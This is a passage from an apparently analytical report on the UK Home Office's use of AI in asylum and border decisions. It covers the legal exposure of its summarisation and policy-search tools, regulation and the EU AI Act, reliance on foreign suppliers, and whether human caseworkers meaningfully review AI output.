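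| Data protection | A breach if summaries are inaccurate, or if applicants aren't told about ACS or can't correct its summaries | The same secrecy, and the pilot's 9% | Whether the Home Office took reasonable steps; whether an exemption applies |
| Equality duty | Compliance not shown | Equality assessment unpublished | Whether officials properly considered the risk of bias |
| Article 3 | Compliance unlikely if safeguards don't control the risk of error | Several safeguards appear to be missing | Whether appeals and other safeguards are good enough |

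The finding on procedural fairness is the firmest. The Home Office told one FOI requester that it wouldn't inform applicants about ACS because the summary is an extra aid and the caseworker must still review the full transcript. The lawyers' argument is persuasive for ACS because a language model can add false details that the applicant could correct. Caseworkers' own notes are also an aid that applicants don't usually see before a decision, but they record what a person noticed in the evidence. The argument is weaker for APS, which mostly deals with conditions in a country and not with what the applicant said.

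Public bodies may not hand their decisions over to someone else without authority. The lawyers side with the Home Office on this point, because they don't think caseworkers are doing this with ACS or APS. They warn that their view could change if caseworkers use the tools differently in practice.

They also suggest alternatives that the Home Office should have considered. Software could index a transcript, for instance by listing the paragraphs where the applicant describes torture, and leave the caseworker to read them. It could still miss a paragraph, but it wouldn't add words to the applicant's account. The Home Office could also make its country notes easier to search, or hire and train more caseworkers.

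#### What has changed since February?

The lawyers wrote before ACS went live. In later checks, 22% of sampled summaries failed, which strengthens their concern about factual mistakes. But checking live summaries is also the kind of monitoring they called for, so the Home Office can now say it is making inquiries. APS would be harder to defend, because specialists have stopped testing it and it still has no public error rate.

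One of the lawyers' factual points also looks weaker. They wrote that they had seen no clear guidance requiring caseworkers to consider all the original evidence. Norris has since told MPs that caseworkers must do so, and the FOI response the lawyers quote already mentioned that requirement for transcripts.

Instructing caseworkers to read everything could make a general legal challenge to the tools harder. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that a policy isn't normally unlawful just because some officials might break the law while following it. The test is whether the policy authorises or approves unlawful conduct. The Home Office could say that it tells caseworkers to do what the law requires. A claimant would then need evidence that the system makes following the instruction unrealistic, such as the productivity targets and the 23 minutes that caseworkers saved on reviewing transcripts.

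An individual challenge could fail for a different reason, because courts must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the mistake. An applicant would have to show that leaving out a detention could have changed the decision, perhaps by pointing out that the caseworker's reasons never mention it.

### How much legal weight does the AI Playbook have?

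The Government Digital Service published the *AI Playbook for the UK Government* in February 2025, after consulting departments including the Home Office. It is guidance, not law, but much of it is strongly worded. For example, departments "must" be clear about how they measure a tool's accuracy and ensure that people know when AI plays a role in a service they use. The Playbook also calls for humans to check high-risk decisions that AI has influenced, and encourages departments to consult civil society.

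Courts normally expect a public body to follow its own published policy unless it has a good reason not to. The lawyers concluded that this probably doesn't give the Home Office a legal duty to follow the Playbook as a whole. They said they might change their minds if a later version had more detailed requirements for particular kinds of decision. They think the Home Office would have to follow its own policy on AI in asylum decisions if it published one.

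Even so, the lawyers expect judges to consider the Playbook when deciding whether a department acted fairly and reasonably. For example, if the Home Office argued in court that it couldn't be expected to tell applicants about ACS, the applicant's lawyer could point out that the government's own guidance calls for something similar. But breaking a rule in the Playbook wouldn't automatically make a decision unlawful, the way breaching a statute might.

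### What the Joint Committee on Human Rights found

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers, called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September. Many laws and regulators cover some AI harms, but no single body coordinates them. The committee launched its inquiry in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions.

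The committee found that regulators can't test AI systems before release or block those with unacceptable risks. It also found that the law mostly applies when someone uses AI, so companies that develop it can pass responsibility to their customers.

That last problem matters less here than it does for a small business that buys a chatbot. The Home Office built IPIC itself and controls how caseworkers use ACS. As a public body, it already has equality and human rights duties that most AI developers don't have. A law for AI developers could make OpenAI or Cognitec disclose more about their models, but the Home Office would still decide whether caseworkers get enough time to read a transcript. The committee's concerns about secrecy and the difficulty of challenging decisions are more relevant to the asylum tools.

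Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 formal recommendations. The committee wants an AI Bill with stricter duties for riskier systems, and prior approval for those that pose a high risk to human rights. Organisations would have to disclose and explain their use of AI where it significantly affects people. Parliament would ban some uses, such as inferring emotions and misusing biometric data, with a consultation on the details.

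It also wants a single, independent regulator with the power to punish wrongdoing. But new powers may not be enough. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that regulators asked for more money and closer cooperation when they gave evidence in February. At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI. Holmes, a member of the House of Lords who is campaigning for an AI law, argues in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now* that dividing the work among so many bodies without AI expertise looks like having "no competent regulator at all".

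The government had two months to reply and did so on 20 November, six days late. Its response emphasised the continuing role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ministers had likewise told the Lords in June that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use". In January they had also written to 19 regulators asking them to publish plans for enabling safe innovation with AI, according to a record of the debate on Parallel Parliament (2026).

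The point of use for the Home Office's tools is an asylum office or a port, and the government's approach could work there if somebody checked the tools regularly. The Information Commissioner covers personal data, the Equality and Human Rights Commission discrimination, and the borders inspector the quality of the Home Office's work, but a tool doesn't need approval from any of them before caseworkers get it.

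### How the EU treats migration systems

The EU's AI Act shows what a dedicated law might look like, though it doesn't bind the Home Office. It classes many migration tools as high-risk, including those that help officials examine asylum and visa applications, assess the risk posed by a traveller, or identify people at a border. Developers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and build in human oversight. Authorities that use the tools must monitor them and assign trained people to oversee them.

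The Act has significant exceptions for migration:

- A tool that only prepares material for an official may escape the high-risk rules if it doesn't profile people or significantly influence the decision.
- Authorities register their high-risk migration tools in a part of the EU database that the public can't see.
- Two people must normally confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this for border control and migration.
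- The restrictions on live facial recognition by police in public places don't cover border control areas.
- Large EU migration databases that are already running have until the end of 2030 to comply.

If the UK copied the Act, the Home Office could argue that ACS falls outside the high-risk rules because it only prepares material for a caseworker. Critics would reply that a summary can significantly influence a decision, as they already argue under existing law. Facial age estimation would probably be harder to exempt, since an officer could rely on the result when deciding whether to treat someone as a child.

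The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those for migration tools until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The Joint Committee thinks the Act, adapted for the UK, could be a starting point for British rules on due diligence.

### Where the government's plans stand

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the "handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July repeated the aim in more cautious terms. More than two years later, the government hasn't introduced an AI Bill.

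Even if Labour kept this promise, the law might do little for asylum applicants. In a transcript published by UK Parliament, a witness told a committee that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". Such a law would impose duties on companies developing the most advanced AI, not on a department that uses an existing model to summarise interviews. ORG is right that Labour hasn't kept its promise, but ORG wants a broader law for immigration than the one Labour promised.

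In October 2026, the government proposed new powers over AI companies in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the amendment would give the government broad discretion to inspect these companies and test their systems, wherever the companies are based. These powers are also aimed at the companies, not at the Home Office's own decisions.

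Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that international principles should come before further national legislation. Business Quarter reports that he wants G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, openness by developers, independent evaluation and beneficial uses of AI. The government has no timetable for an AI Bill. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

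Burnham's central principle, set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), is that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Ministers could say the asylum tools already meet it, because a caseworker takes every decision. The principle is too general to settle how much of the transcript the caseworker must read.

#### Two conventions

The UK has signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a separate treaty from the European Convention on Human Rights, but hasn't ratified it. States that ratify the AI convention must assess the risks AI poses to human rights and provide safeguards for people whose rights it significantly affects. The Joint Committee wants an AI Bill to give full effect to the treaty. Ratification alone wouldn't let an asylum applicant enforce the treaty in a British court, because treaties don't become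 part of UK law until Parliament legislates.

The government's plan to "modernise" concerns the older Convention. In November 2025, under Keir Starmer, it proposed a law to narrow how courts apply Article 8 in immigration cases. It also said it would work with other countries to change how courts interpret Article 3's ban on inhuman or degrading treatment. The first change needs only an Act of Parliament, but the UK can't rewrite the Convention alone.

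Both proposals could affect the use of AI in immigration, though neither is about AI. If courts gave less weight to private life in immigration cases, some immigration tools could become harder to challenge, depending on whether the new law covered surveillance or only decisions about who may stay. A narrower reading of Article 3 would protect fewer people from removal, but the Home Office would still have to assess the remaining claims rigorously. Duties under data protection and public law would stay the same unless Parliament changed them too.

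### Is it a vacuum?

Existing law has already stopped or changed Home Office practices, so "vacuum" is the wrong word. The visa tool ended after a legal challenge, the High Court ruled against blanket phone seizures, and the government had to amend the immigration exemption. None of those results needed a law on AI. But in all three cases, people outside government had to discover the problem and take it to court. Bringing a claim takes money, legal help and enough information, and an applicant who doesn't know that ACS exists has little chance of doing so.

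Scattered law and weak enforcement explain most of the problem, but the law also has gaps. The Home Office can roll out a high-risk tool without any regulator's approval, and no general law requires it to publish a tool's error rate. When a human formally makes the decision, the Home Office also has no clear statutory duty to tell the person affected that AI was involved. Parliament could close all three gaps for government departments without waiting for an international agreement on frontier AI.

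## Who supplies the technology, and does reliance on foreign firms matter?

American companies supply the Channel towers and the language model behind the two asylum tools. But the Home Office built IPIC and trained the marriage model itself, and it hired a British company to develop Cerberus. So Chiusi is right that foreign firms supply "much" of the technology. The Open Rights Group press release says "most", which may be true but is harder to establish. The asylum tools show how much a department can depend on a supplier's decisions, although a British supplier could cause many of the same problems.

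### System by system

| System | Supplier | Country | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS and APS | OpenAI (model) and Microsoft (cloud) | US | Not established |
| Facial age estimation | Akhter Computers, with Cognitec as subcontractor | UK and Germany | £322,000 for three years from June 2026 |
| IPIC | Home Office | UK | Built in-house |
| Mobile phone searches | Not established | – | – |
| "Sham" marriage flags | Home Office | UK | Trained in-house; any outside help not established |
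| Live facial recognition | Not established | – | – |
| Drones | Tekever, Parrot and reportedly Anduril | Portugal, France and US | Values not established |
| Satellites | Not established | – | – |
| Surveillance towers | Anduril | US | £21.1 million, June 2022 to June 2026 |
| Cerberus | BAE Systems | UK | Development contract ended in August 2025 |

*"Not established" doesn't mean that the Home Office has withheld the information.*

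Chiusi lists ten systems, counting ACS and APS separately and drones and satellites together. Foreign companies supply at least part of five, exactly half. If the facial recognition or the phone searches also use foreign software, "most" is correct.

The Israeli part of the claim is the hardest to check. *Ready for Farage?* (Colbert, 2026) found that seven suppliers to US immigration enforcement had also held British public contracts. One of them is Cellebrite, an Israeli company that makes tools for extracting data from phones. This makes Cellebrite a plausible supplier for the phone searches, but it doesn't show that the company's software sifts migrants' phones. A list of border contractors published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) includes the Israeli defence company Elbit Systems but doesn't give the purpose of its contract.

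The Centre was summarising a study that counted more than £3.77 billion in contracts for border security and small boat crossings since 2015. The figure isn't specific to AI, since the contractors include a caterer, a coach company and a car hire firm.

The study's researchers found no record of Anduril selling a tower to the Home Office. About five weeks after the Centre's report, the government's procurement website, Contracts Finder, published *Common Operating Picture & Command Interface (COPCI) contract* (2025), a notice showing that the Home Office had awarded Anduril's British subsidiary £21.1 million nearly three years earlier. The notice doesn't mention towers, but it classes the purchase as radar surveillance equipment, and openDemocracy reports that Anduril supplied both towers and software to Border Force. It isn't clear whether the £21.1 million includes Anduril's first contract,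 worth roughly £16 million.

### How a department gets locked in

A buyer is locked in when switching suppliers would cost so much, or take so long, that it stays with its current one even if a better product is available. A series of reasonable decisions can lead to this. If a tower's software stores its records in a format that only the manufacturer's programs can read, a new supplier can't use those records. Staff also tend to prefer equipment they know. In the Home Office's *Drones from ARIS funding* (2025), a unit buying two drones for covert work said it picked a Parrot model because the small boats command already used and recommended it. That probably saved on training, but it also gave the Home Office more equipment to replace if it ever leaves Parrot.

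Maintenance can have the same effect, even with a British supplier. Chess Dynamics designed and installed the Sea Eagle cameras on the government's border vessels. In July 2026, the Home Office asked for repairs and parts with a manufacturer's warranty in its *Market Engagement for the Maintenance of Sea Eagle Camera System* (2026). Six weeks later it awarded the work directly to the original manufacturer, according to its *Transparency notice for Maintenance for Sea Eagle Camera System* (2026).

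The towers could be harder to replace than a camera. In July 2025 the Home Office planned a new Channel surveillance service in which the supplier would own the hardware, find land for it and operate it. The department wouldn't be left with obsolete towers, but it could lose both the equipment and the sites if it changed supplier. The plan covered the coast from Ramsgate to Hastings and required full operation within six months of the award. Anduril already had at least eight towers on that stretch, so a competitor would have struggled to be ready as quickly.

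The same plan also protected against lock-in by requiring the service to send its data to a server the Home Office owned. The Ministry of Defence did something similar in 2021, when it rented a perimeter security system from Anduril and required it to work with the ministry's own SAPIENT software. A buyer with its own record of the data can compare suppliers and keep its history when it changes them.

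Contract terms can also weaken outside scrutiny. If a supplier gets the department to agree that prices, test results or technical documents are confidential, the department has a reason to refuse FOI requests for them, and competitors can't tell what price or performance they would have to beat.

### What happens when the asylum tools' model retires?

The two asylum tools run on GPT-4o through Azure AI Foundry, a Microsoft service for renting AI models, according to Open Rights Group's October briefing. The Home Office doesn't have its own copy of the model, so it sends each transcript to Microsoft's platform and gets a summary back. The summarisation tool therefore works only as long as Microsoft offers GPT-4o.

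Microsoft's published schedule lists 1 October 2026 as the retirement date for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 as the suggested replacement. Private DevOps, a cloud management company, gives the same date for the November 2024 version and writes that Microsoft doesn't extend these dates. Every request to a retired model returns an error, according to an answer on a Microsoft support page.

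ORG published its briefing 11 days after that date and still named GPT-4o. The simplest explanation is that the Home Office had already switched, and ORG was relying on ministers' answers from August or earlier. Alternatively, the tools might use a fine-tuned model, which a customer has trained further on its own examples. Microsoft will run fine-tuned copies of one GPT-4o version until 31 March 2027. If the Home Office hasn't already changed models, it will need to soon.

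Every published error rate for ACS predates October. If the Home Office has moved to GPT-5.1, the 22% failure rate applies to a tool that caseworkers no longer use. The newer model may well make fewer mistakes, but the Home Office wrote its prompts for the old one, and the same instructions could make the new model leave out different facts. The Home Office could check by running the same transcripts through both models and asking specialists to mark the summaries without knowing which model produced them. Microsoft's schedule determines when this test is needed, whether or not specialists are available to do it.

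The Home Office could still stop using these tools or change suppliers. If ACS stopped working, caseworkers would go back to reading transcripts without a summary, which took them about 23 minutes longer in the pilot. Changing to another model on Microsoft's platform is much easier than replacing a row of towers. Leaving Microsoft would be harder, since the Home Office would have to repeat its security checks and reconnect the tools to its other systems. If it ran a model with downloadable weights on its own servers, no supplier could retire the model, but the department would need the hardware and staff to maintain it.

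### Cost and bargaining power

A supplier can charge more when the buyer has no good alternative. The Anduril contract is the clearest reason for concern, because the Home Office didn't advertise it. Contracts Finder lists general reasons for this type of award, such as extreme urgency or only one supplier being able to do the work, but not which one applied in 2022.

Anduril's contract cost about £5.3 million a year. The Home Office's *Common Operating Picture & Command Interface (COPCI)* (2025) gave an estimated value of about £12 million over two years, or £6 million a year, for a planned contract that appears to have been its successor. The plan had the same title as Anduril's contract and an expected start date of 22 June 2026, the day that contract ended. Three years into Anduril's contract, the Home Office wasn't expecting a lower price. This isn't evidence that Anduril overcharged,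 because prices in general had risen and the new service may have included more.

For facial age estimation, however, the Home Office had several companies to choose from. It invited bids for an algorithm in September 2025, with a contract value of £1.3 million (Home Office, 2025). The contract that Akhter and Cognitec won, apparently from this competition, is worth about a quarter of that. The Home Office may have bought less than it first planned, but competition seems to affect the price more than a supplier's location does.

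### Control over data and updates

Several American companies may handle an asylum applicant's words. According to Open Rights Group, the Home Office runs ACS on Microsoft's cloud and stores the tool's data on Amazon's. US law can require American companies to hand over data they control, even if they store it in another country. That is a serious risk in principle for someone who has described torture or named relatives in an interview, but the existence of this power doesn't show that anyone has used it to get asylum interviews.

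The Home Office does consider data control in at least some purchases. In explaining its choice, the unit that bought the Parrot drones cited compliance with data protection law, a default setting against sharing data, and a secure supply chain. These features depend on the product and its contract, so a British drone would not necessarily have them.

Updates are a more immediate problem, as the retirement of GPT-4o shows, and they can affect the towers too. The Ministry of Defence's 2021 deal with Anduril was a subscription that included software updates. If the Home Office has similar terms, a new version of the software could change which objects trigger an alert, even if the tower hardware stays the same. It might get better at spotting dinghies or miss some that the old version found. The Home Office needs the right to test updates before they go live and reject bad ones, wherever the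 software comes from.

### Influence on policy

Suppliers' access to government is much easier to show than their influence on its policy. Colbert reports that Palantir, an American data company, has had more than £670 million in current and past UK government contracts. Palantir has also reportedly held talks with the Home Office about helping the border service deal with small boats. Anduril supplies command software to the British Army and equipment to Border Force. Companies this well established have plenty of opportunities to suggest what the government should buy next.

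A company trying to win a contract isn't necessarily shaping policy. The last three prime ministers before Andy Burnham all promised to reduce small boat crossings, an issue voters cared about regardless of what Anduril was selling. Chiusi's recommendation to curb corporate influence would be more persuasive with an example of a minister adopting a supplier's proposal against officials' advice, or of a tender written so that only one company could win.

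Colbert is also concerned that a future Reform UK government could inherit these tools and use them for mass deportations. The Labour MP Clive Lewis told him that Labour should act now to prevent this. Switching to British suppliers wouldn't remove the risk. The Home Office built IPIC itself, so a new government could change its rules without a supplier's agreement.

### The case for buying abroad

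Anduril already had a product in large-scale use. According to Defense Daily's *CBP Awards Anduril $363 Million For Extended Range Surveillance Towers*, the US border agency has deployed more than 350 of its standard towers. In December 2025 the agency ordered more than 200 longer-range towers at less than about $1.8 million each, and Anduril was building more than 15 a month. A British company starting from nothing would have needed years to reach that scale, and the Home Office would have had to pay for its early mistakes. Long use also gives a buyer more evidence to examine, though the deaths near the American towers show that it doesn't prove the towers save lives.

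The argument is also strong for language models, because training a leading model costs far more than a department could justify spending to save caseworkers 23 minutes. The argument is weaker where British companies already have suitable products. In 2021 a government buyer at the Home Office's headquarters paid the London company Yoti £290,250 for an age estimation proof of concept, according to Contracts Finder (2021). The notice doesn't mention asylum, and Cognitec may have offered a better or cheaper algorithm four years later, but the Home Office can't easily argue that no British product was available.

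### An "AI maker"?

The government says it wants the UK to be an "AI maker" rather than an "AI taker". *UK Budget 2026* (Chapman, 2026) reports that the October 2026 Budget included £700 million for AI, which the government presented as a way to strengthen cyber security and sovereignty, and priority access to the electricity grid for important data centres. The £700 million is about 33 times the value of the Anduril contract. But a data centre in Britain can still run an American model, and a foreign company would then decide when to retire the software, even though the UK controlled the building.

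The Home Office buys from smaller British companies as well as foreign firms. Carbon60, for example, beat two other bidders to a £4 million contract for combining maritime data (the Home Office's *Digital Maritime Security Capabilites* (2025)). The Anduril, Carbon60 and Akhter contracts total roughly £25 million, of which 83% goes to Anduril. Three contracts are too few to represent all the spending, and including BAE's work on Cerberus could considerably change the balance between foreign and British suppliers.

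The government also has a competing ambition to bring AI into public services quickly. In a passage quoted by Electronic Immigration Network, Chiusi notes that the government calls the UK an "adoption nation". A department under pressure to adopt AI this year will usually buy a product that already works, and for language models and surveillance towers that has meant buying from American firms. For the UK to become a maker of these technologies, the government would have to let some departments wait for a British product or pay more for one.

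## How does the government defend its use of AI?

The Home Office mainly argues that AI helps caseworkers deal with asylum claims faster and that a trained person still decides every claim. The argument for speed is strong, because long waits are expensive and hard on applicants, but no published figures show that the tools have shortened the queue. Having a person decide protects applicants only if caseworkers notice the software's mistakes, and the Home Office hasn't published evidence that they do.

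### The backlog and its cost

The number of asylum cases waiting for a first decision fell from 134,000 in June 2023 to 32,400 in June 2026, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *Asylum statistics* (Kirk-Wade, 2026). Ministers usually count people instead, since one case can cover a whole family. The Home Office's *How the government has gripped the migration system in 6 charts* (2026), published on 26 November, gives a queue of 41,000 people, down from nearly 119,000 in July 2024.

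Lithgow and Jones report in *Number of asylum seekers in hotels down 50%* that the Home Office spent £4.36 billion on asylum in 2025–26, 8% less than the year before. It was the second annual fall in a row. The Home Office says it has cut the bill by £1 billion, apparently over those two years.

Delay costs so much because of accommodation. Hotels cost £9 million a day at the peak, and the number of people in them peaked at about 56,000 in September 2023. If the two peaks coincided, each person cost about £160 a day.

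A shorter wait is therefore worth much more than the caseworker time saved. In the pilots, the two asylum tools together appeared to save about an hour per case. Across the 82,600 applications made in 2025, that is the work of about 50 full-time caseworkers, whose pay is very little next to £4.36 billion. But if the 13,000 people now in hotels each left a week earlier, the Home Office would save about £15 million.

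But a quick decision doesn't always get someone out of a hotel, because people who appeal can usually stay in government accommodation. A fast refusal may only move them from waiting for a decision to waiting for an appeal. Refusals rose by 23% in the year to June 2026, to 73,478 people, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Asylum claims decline by 21% in year ending June 2026*. The backlog of asylum appeals nearly doubled in a year, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*.

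#### Did AI shorten the queue?

Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) can't explain most of the fall between June 2023 and June 2026, because more than four-fifths of it had happened by the end of 2025, months before all caseworkers had the tool.

Asylum Policy Search (APS) is a more plausible cause of the 56% fall in the number of people waiting in the year to June 2026, because caseworkers had it for almost all of that year. But 115,872 people got a first decision that year, about the same as the year before, while new claims fell by 21% to 85,891. The queue shrank faster mainly because fewer people were joining it.

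APS may still have helped if fewer caseworkers made the same number of decisions, or if the cases became harder. Checking this would require the Home Office to publish decisions per caseworker, adjusted for case type. The queue has also nearly stopped shrinking. It stood at 40,168 people in June, slightly below the 41,000 that ministers cited in November.

### Why speed matters to applicants

People waiting for a decision usually can't work, and many live in hotels or, increasingly, in former military barracks. A refugee who gets an answer sooner can look for a job and a home. If caseworkers spend less time on each decision, they can also interview the next person sooner.

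A good search tool could help caseworkers when conditions in a country change quickly, as they did in Syria. After the Assad regime collapsed in December 2024, the Home Office had to reconsider what Syrians would face if they returned. The share of Syrians it granted protection or other leave fell from 98% in the year to June 2025 to 10% a year later. A caseworker who relies on memory or an old document could get such a claim badly wrong, and APS could help them find the current guidance. But rapid change also makes errors in APS more dangerous, because an answer based on outdated guidance could mislead many caseworkers at once.

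Open Rights Group (ORG) doesn't dispute that AI may have benefits. Its *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) records ORG's view that government use of AI could reduce costs, but that saving money should never weaken basic legal protections. The disagreement is mostly about accuracy. A faster decision helps a refugee if it is right, but a wrong refusal can lead to months of waiting for an appeal or, if the appeal fails, removal to a dangerous country.

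### Are unaided decisions any better?

Human caseworkers made many mistakes before they had these tools. Kirk-Wade writes that from 2004 to 2021, 76% of the main applicants refused by the Home Office appealed, and 33% of decided appeals succeeded. Multiplying the two rates suggests that up to a quarter of refusals were overturned. More recently, about two in five refusals that reached a hearing in 2025 were overturned, and inspectors found only 54% of sampled decisions satisfactory.

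An article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, says asylum decisions have repeatedly been shown to be prone to bias and arbitrariness. It notes an argument that AI could, in principle, reduce errors and unequal treatment. Critics are therefore unfair when they compare the tools with a perfect caseworker rather than a tired one who skims a long transcript at the end of the day.

The poor record of human decisions is a good reason to try something new, but a weaker reason to use these particular tools. Much of the inconsistency comes from how caseworkers judge whether someone is telling the truth, and two caseworkers can still disagree about that after reading the same accurate summary.

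A careless caseworker affects only the people whose claims they handle, but if the model tends to leave out a certain kind of fact, such as threats that an applicant describes indirectly, it could do so in thousands of claims. A fault repeated across claims is easier to fix once somebody finds it, but finding it requires regular testing.

### What the Home Office said in October

The Home Office gave WIRED and the *Guardian* similar statements in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. It told WIRED that trained caseworkers make asylum decisions and use AI only to help them navigate interview records and policy information. The tools "cannot be used in isolation and do not make decisions on claims," a spokesperson said. In response to Chiusi's report, the department told the *Guardian* that AI "does not replace or automate the role of human decision-makers."

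Neither asylum tool recommends an outcome, so the government's defence is a good answer to anyone who thinks that ChatGPT grants or refuses asylum. Bell Ribeiro-Addy, for example, told WIRED that decisions about people's lives should rest on facts and an understanding of harm, and that it wasn't appropriate for machines to be "doing that".

The passages that Bot Mutiny quotes from the statements don't address most of Chiusi's other complaints. They don't explain why the public can't see error rates for the border systems, or how the Home Office tests its tools for bias. The department may have said more, since a newspaper may quote only part of a reply.

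The spokesperson also told WIRED that the Home Office regularly monitors the tools and would publish updated evaluations of the rollout, but the quoted statement doesn't include a date. According to Illingworth, the only public evaluation as of 23 October covered the 2024 pilots. No later evaluation is known.

The government's enthusiasm for AI goes well beyond asylum. In its 2030 digital strategy, the Home Office (2025) credits digital services with smoother border crossings and faster passport applications, and promises to embrace "the advantages of AI and automation". Passports are a much easier case, though, because most applicants want the same result as the department. They will also probably notice a wrong date of birth on their passport, whereas asylum applicants never see the AI summary.

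### The ministers responsible

Shabana Mahmood, who was still home secretary in late November, is responsible for the whole Home Office. The junior minister most directly responsible for the asylum tools changed during the summer. Open Rights Group published two letters about the tools, one signed by Alex Norris on 22 June and the other by Anna Turley, Minister of State for Border Security and Asylum, on 7 August.

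Keir Starmer was prime minister when the government proposed its human rights reforms in November 2025, and Andy Burnham had replaced him by late August 2026. The government's defence of the tools doesn't appear to have changed as a result. Norris told MPs in April that the designers of ACS had followed the "Human in the Loop" principle, and the department made much the same argument in October. In December, Bacciarelli (2026) urged Burnham's government to deal with the wider harms that AI is causing in the UK, in *Andy Burnham's Government Must Start Putting People Before AI Firms*.

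### Does a human really decide?

Norris told MPs that it is "not possible" for caseworkers to use ACS to decide a claim. That is true in the sense that the software has no button for granting or refusing asylum. But he did not explain in his answer what would stop a caseworker from basing a decision on the summary alone.

A case from July suggests that officials can sign off decisions without checking the AI's output. According to Bot Mutiny, a UK judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused the asylum claim of a Moroccan woman and her child. WIRED didn't report whether ACS or APS was involved, and inspectors have found caseworkers using ChatGPT and Copilot inappropriately, so the document may have come from another tool. If the judge was right, though, an official issued the refusal without checking that the document existed.

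#### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there is good evidence against it. People may act on a false suggestion, such as an invented date. They may also overlook something important, such as a second detention, because the machine's summary left it out.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested this on 27 radiologists. Each rated 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

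Caseworkers have the whole transcript, but the radiologists also had the whole scan, and wrong suggestions still misled them. Those suggestions directly answered the question the radiologists had to decide, whereas ACS only summarises an interview, so it may influence caseworkers less. The study is a reason to test caseworkers, but it doesn't measure how often they miss errors.

A second study suggests that the problem isn't unique to machines. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments with 2,854 people in the Netherlands, nearly half of them civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. A hurried colleague's summary might therefore mislead a caseworker as easily as an AI summary.

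In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from a person or an algorithm. This pattern didn't appear in the third experiment, with the civil servants. The researchers suggest that a Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, shortly before the experiment, had made officials more alert to bias. British caseworkers may be less alert. If caseworkers who already distrust applicants from a certain country are quicker to believe a summary that makes one of those applicants look inconsistent, human review will be least effective for the applicants who most need it.

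#### When the software chooses what people see

A person can't reject a suggestion they never receive, as Froude (2026) argues about the US Department of Homeland Security in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*. American policy requires extra safeguards when an AI system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that seriously affects someone's rights or safety. The department says its Anduril surveillance towers don't meet this test because the AI "merely alerts" agents to things it was trained to detect. Froude replies that these alerts determine where the department sends armed agents.

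Froude goes too far in calling it a myth that people can review AI output independently. Someone can be influenced by a summary and still find its mistakes, and being influenced by an accurate summary does no harm. But the argument about the towers is convincing and also applies to the British ones. An operator can check an alert against the camera image, but finding a dinghy that the software failed to flag would mean watching the raw video, which is the work the software is supposed to replace.

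The phrase "a human decides" covers very different situations. A caseworker reading a summary can open the transcript and find what is missing, but a border officer searching a lorry flagged by Cerberus will probably never look inside the lorries it didn't flag.

### What would make human review real?

Caseworkers need time to review the evidence properly, but most of those whom inspectors surveyed said managers put quantity first. If the Home Office responds to the pilot's 23-minute saving by raising targets, caseworkers will have no more time to check summaries than before. It could instead leave them part of the saved time to read the transcript.

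Caseworkers have the transcript, but finding one statement in 50 pages is slow. Adding a page reference to each sentence of a summary would help them catch invented details, but not omissions.

An official must be able to overrule the software without extra work or fear of blame. That fear could matter most in facial age estimation. Suppose the software estimates that someone is 22, but an officer treats them as a child. If the person turns out to be an adult, the officer may look foolish for ignoring the estimate, whereas an officer who follows it and sends a child to adult accommodation can blame the software. The Home Office would need to review both kinds of mistake equally seriously.

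The Home Office should count how often officials reject the software's recommendations, but that count alone is weak evidence of accuracy. Suppose officials review 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and reject only ten of the wrong ones. The 1% rejection rate could make the tool look accurate, and only a separate check would find the other 90 mistakes. The ACS feedback inbox is an equally poor guide to accuracy because caseworkers can report only the errors they notice.

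Appeals offer another check, but Eastern Eye reports that immigration judges have also had training on AI, using a restricted version of Microsoft Copilot that can outline and summarise cases but can't analyse evidence. It can also comment on whether a decision deals with everything the parties raised, which might help a judge catch an omission. AI experts and barristers warn that current models are unreliable and need close monitoring. If a judge relied on a second faulty summary, the applicant could lose the benefit of a fresh look at the case.

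### Will anyone inspect the tools?

The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI) may examine the tools next year. According to Bot Mutiny, Sara Alsherif of ORG told WIRED that the inspectorate had asked the group for more information while drawing up its list of topics. The inspectorate said it was aware of concerns about AI and pointed to its earlier finding that APS's "effectiveness and reliability were varied". It would not confirm which topics it was considering until it published its annual priorities, and by late October it had not announced an inspection.

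ORG wrote on 12 October that no independent inspection of the tools had taken place. This is true of ACS in live use, but it slightly understates the inspectorate's earlier work, which included a survey of caseworkers who had used APS. A dedicated inspection could go much further by comparing summaries with transcripts, watching caseworkers use the summaries and finding out what happens to those that fail. However, the inspector can only recommend changes and cannot order the Home Office to make them.

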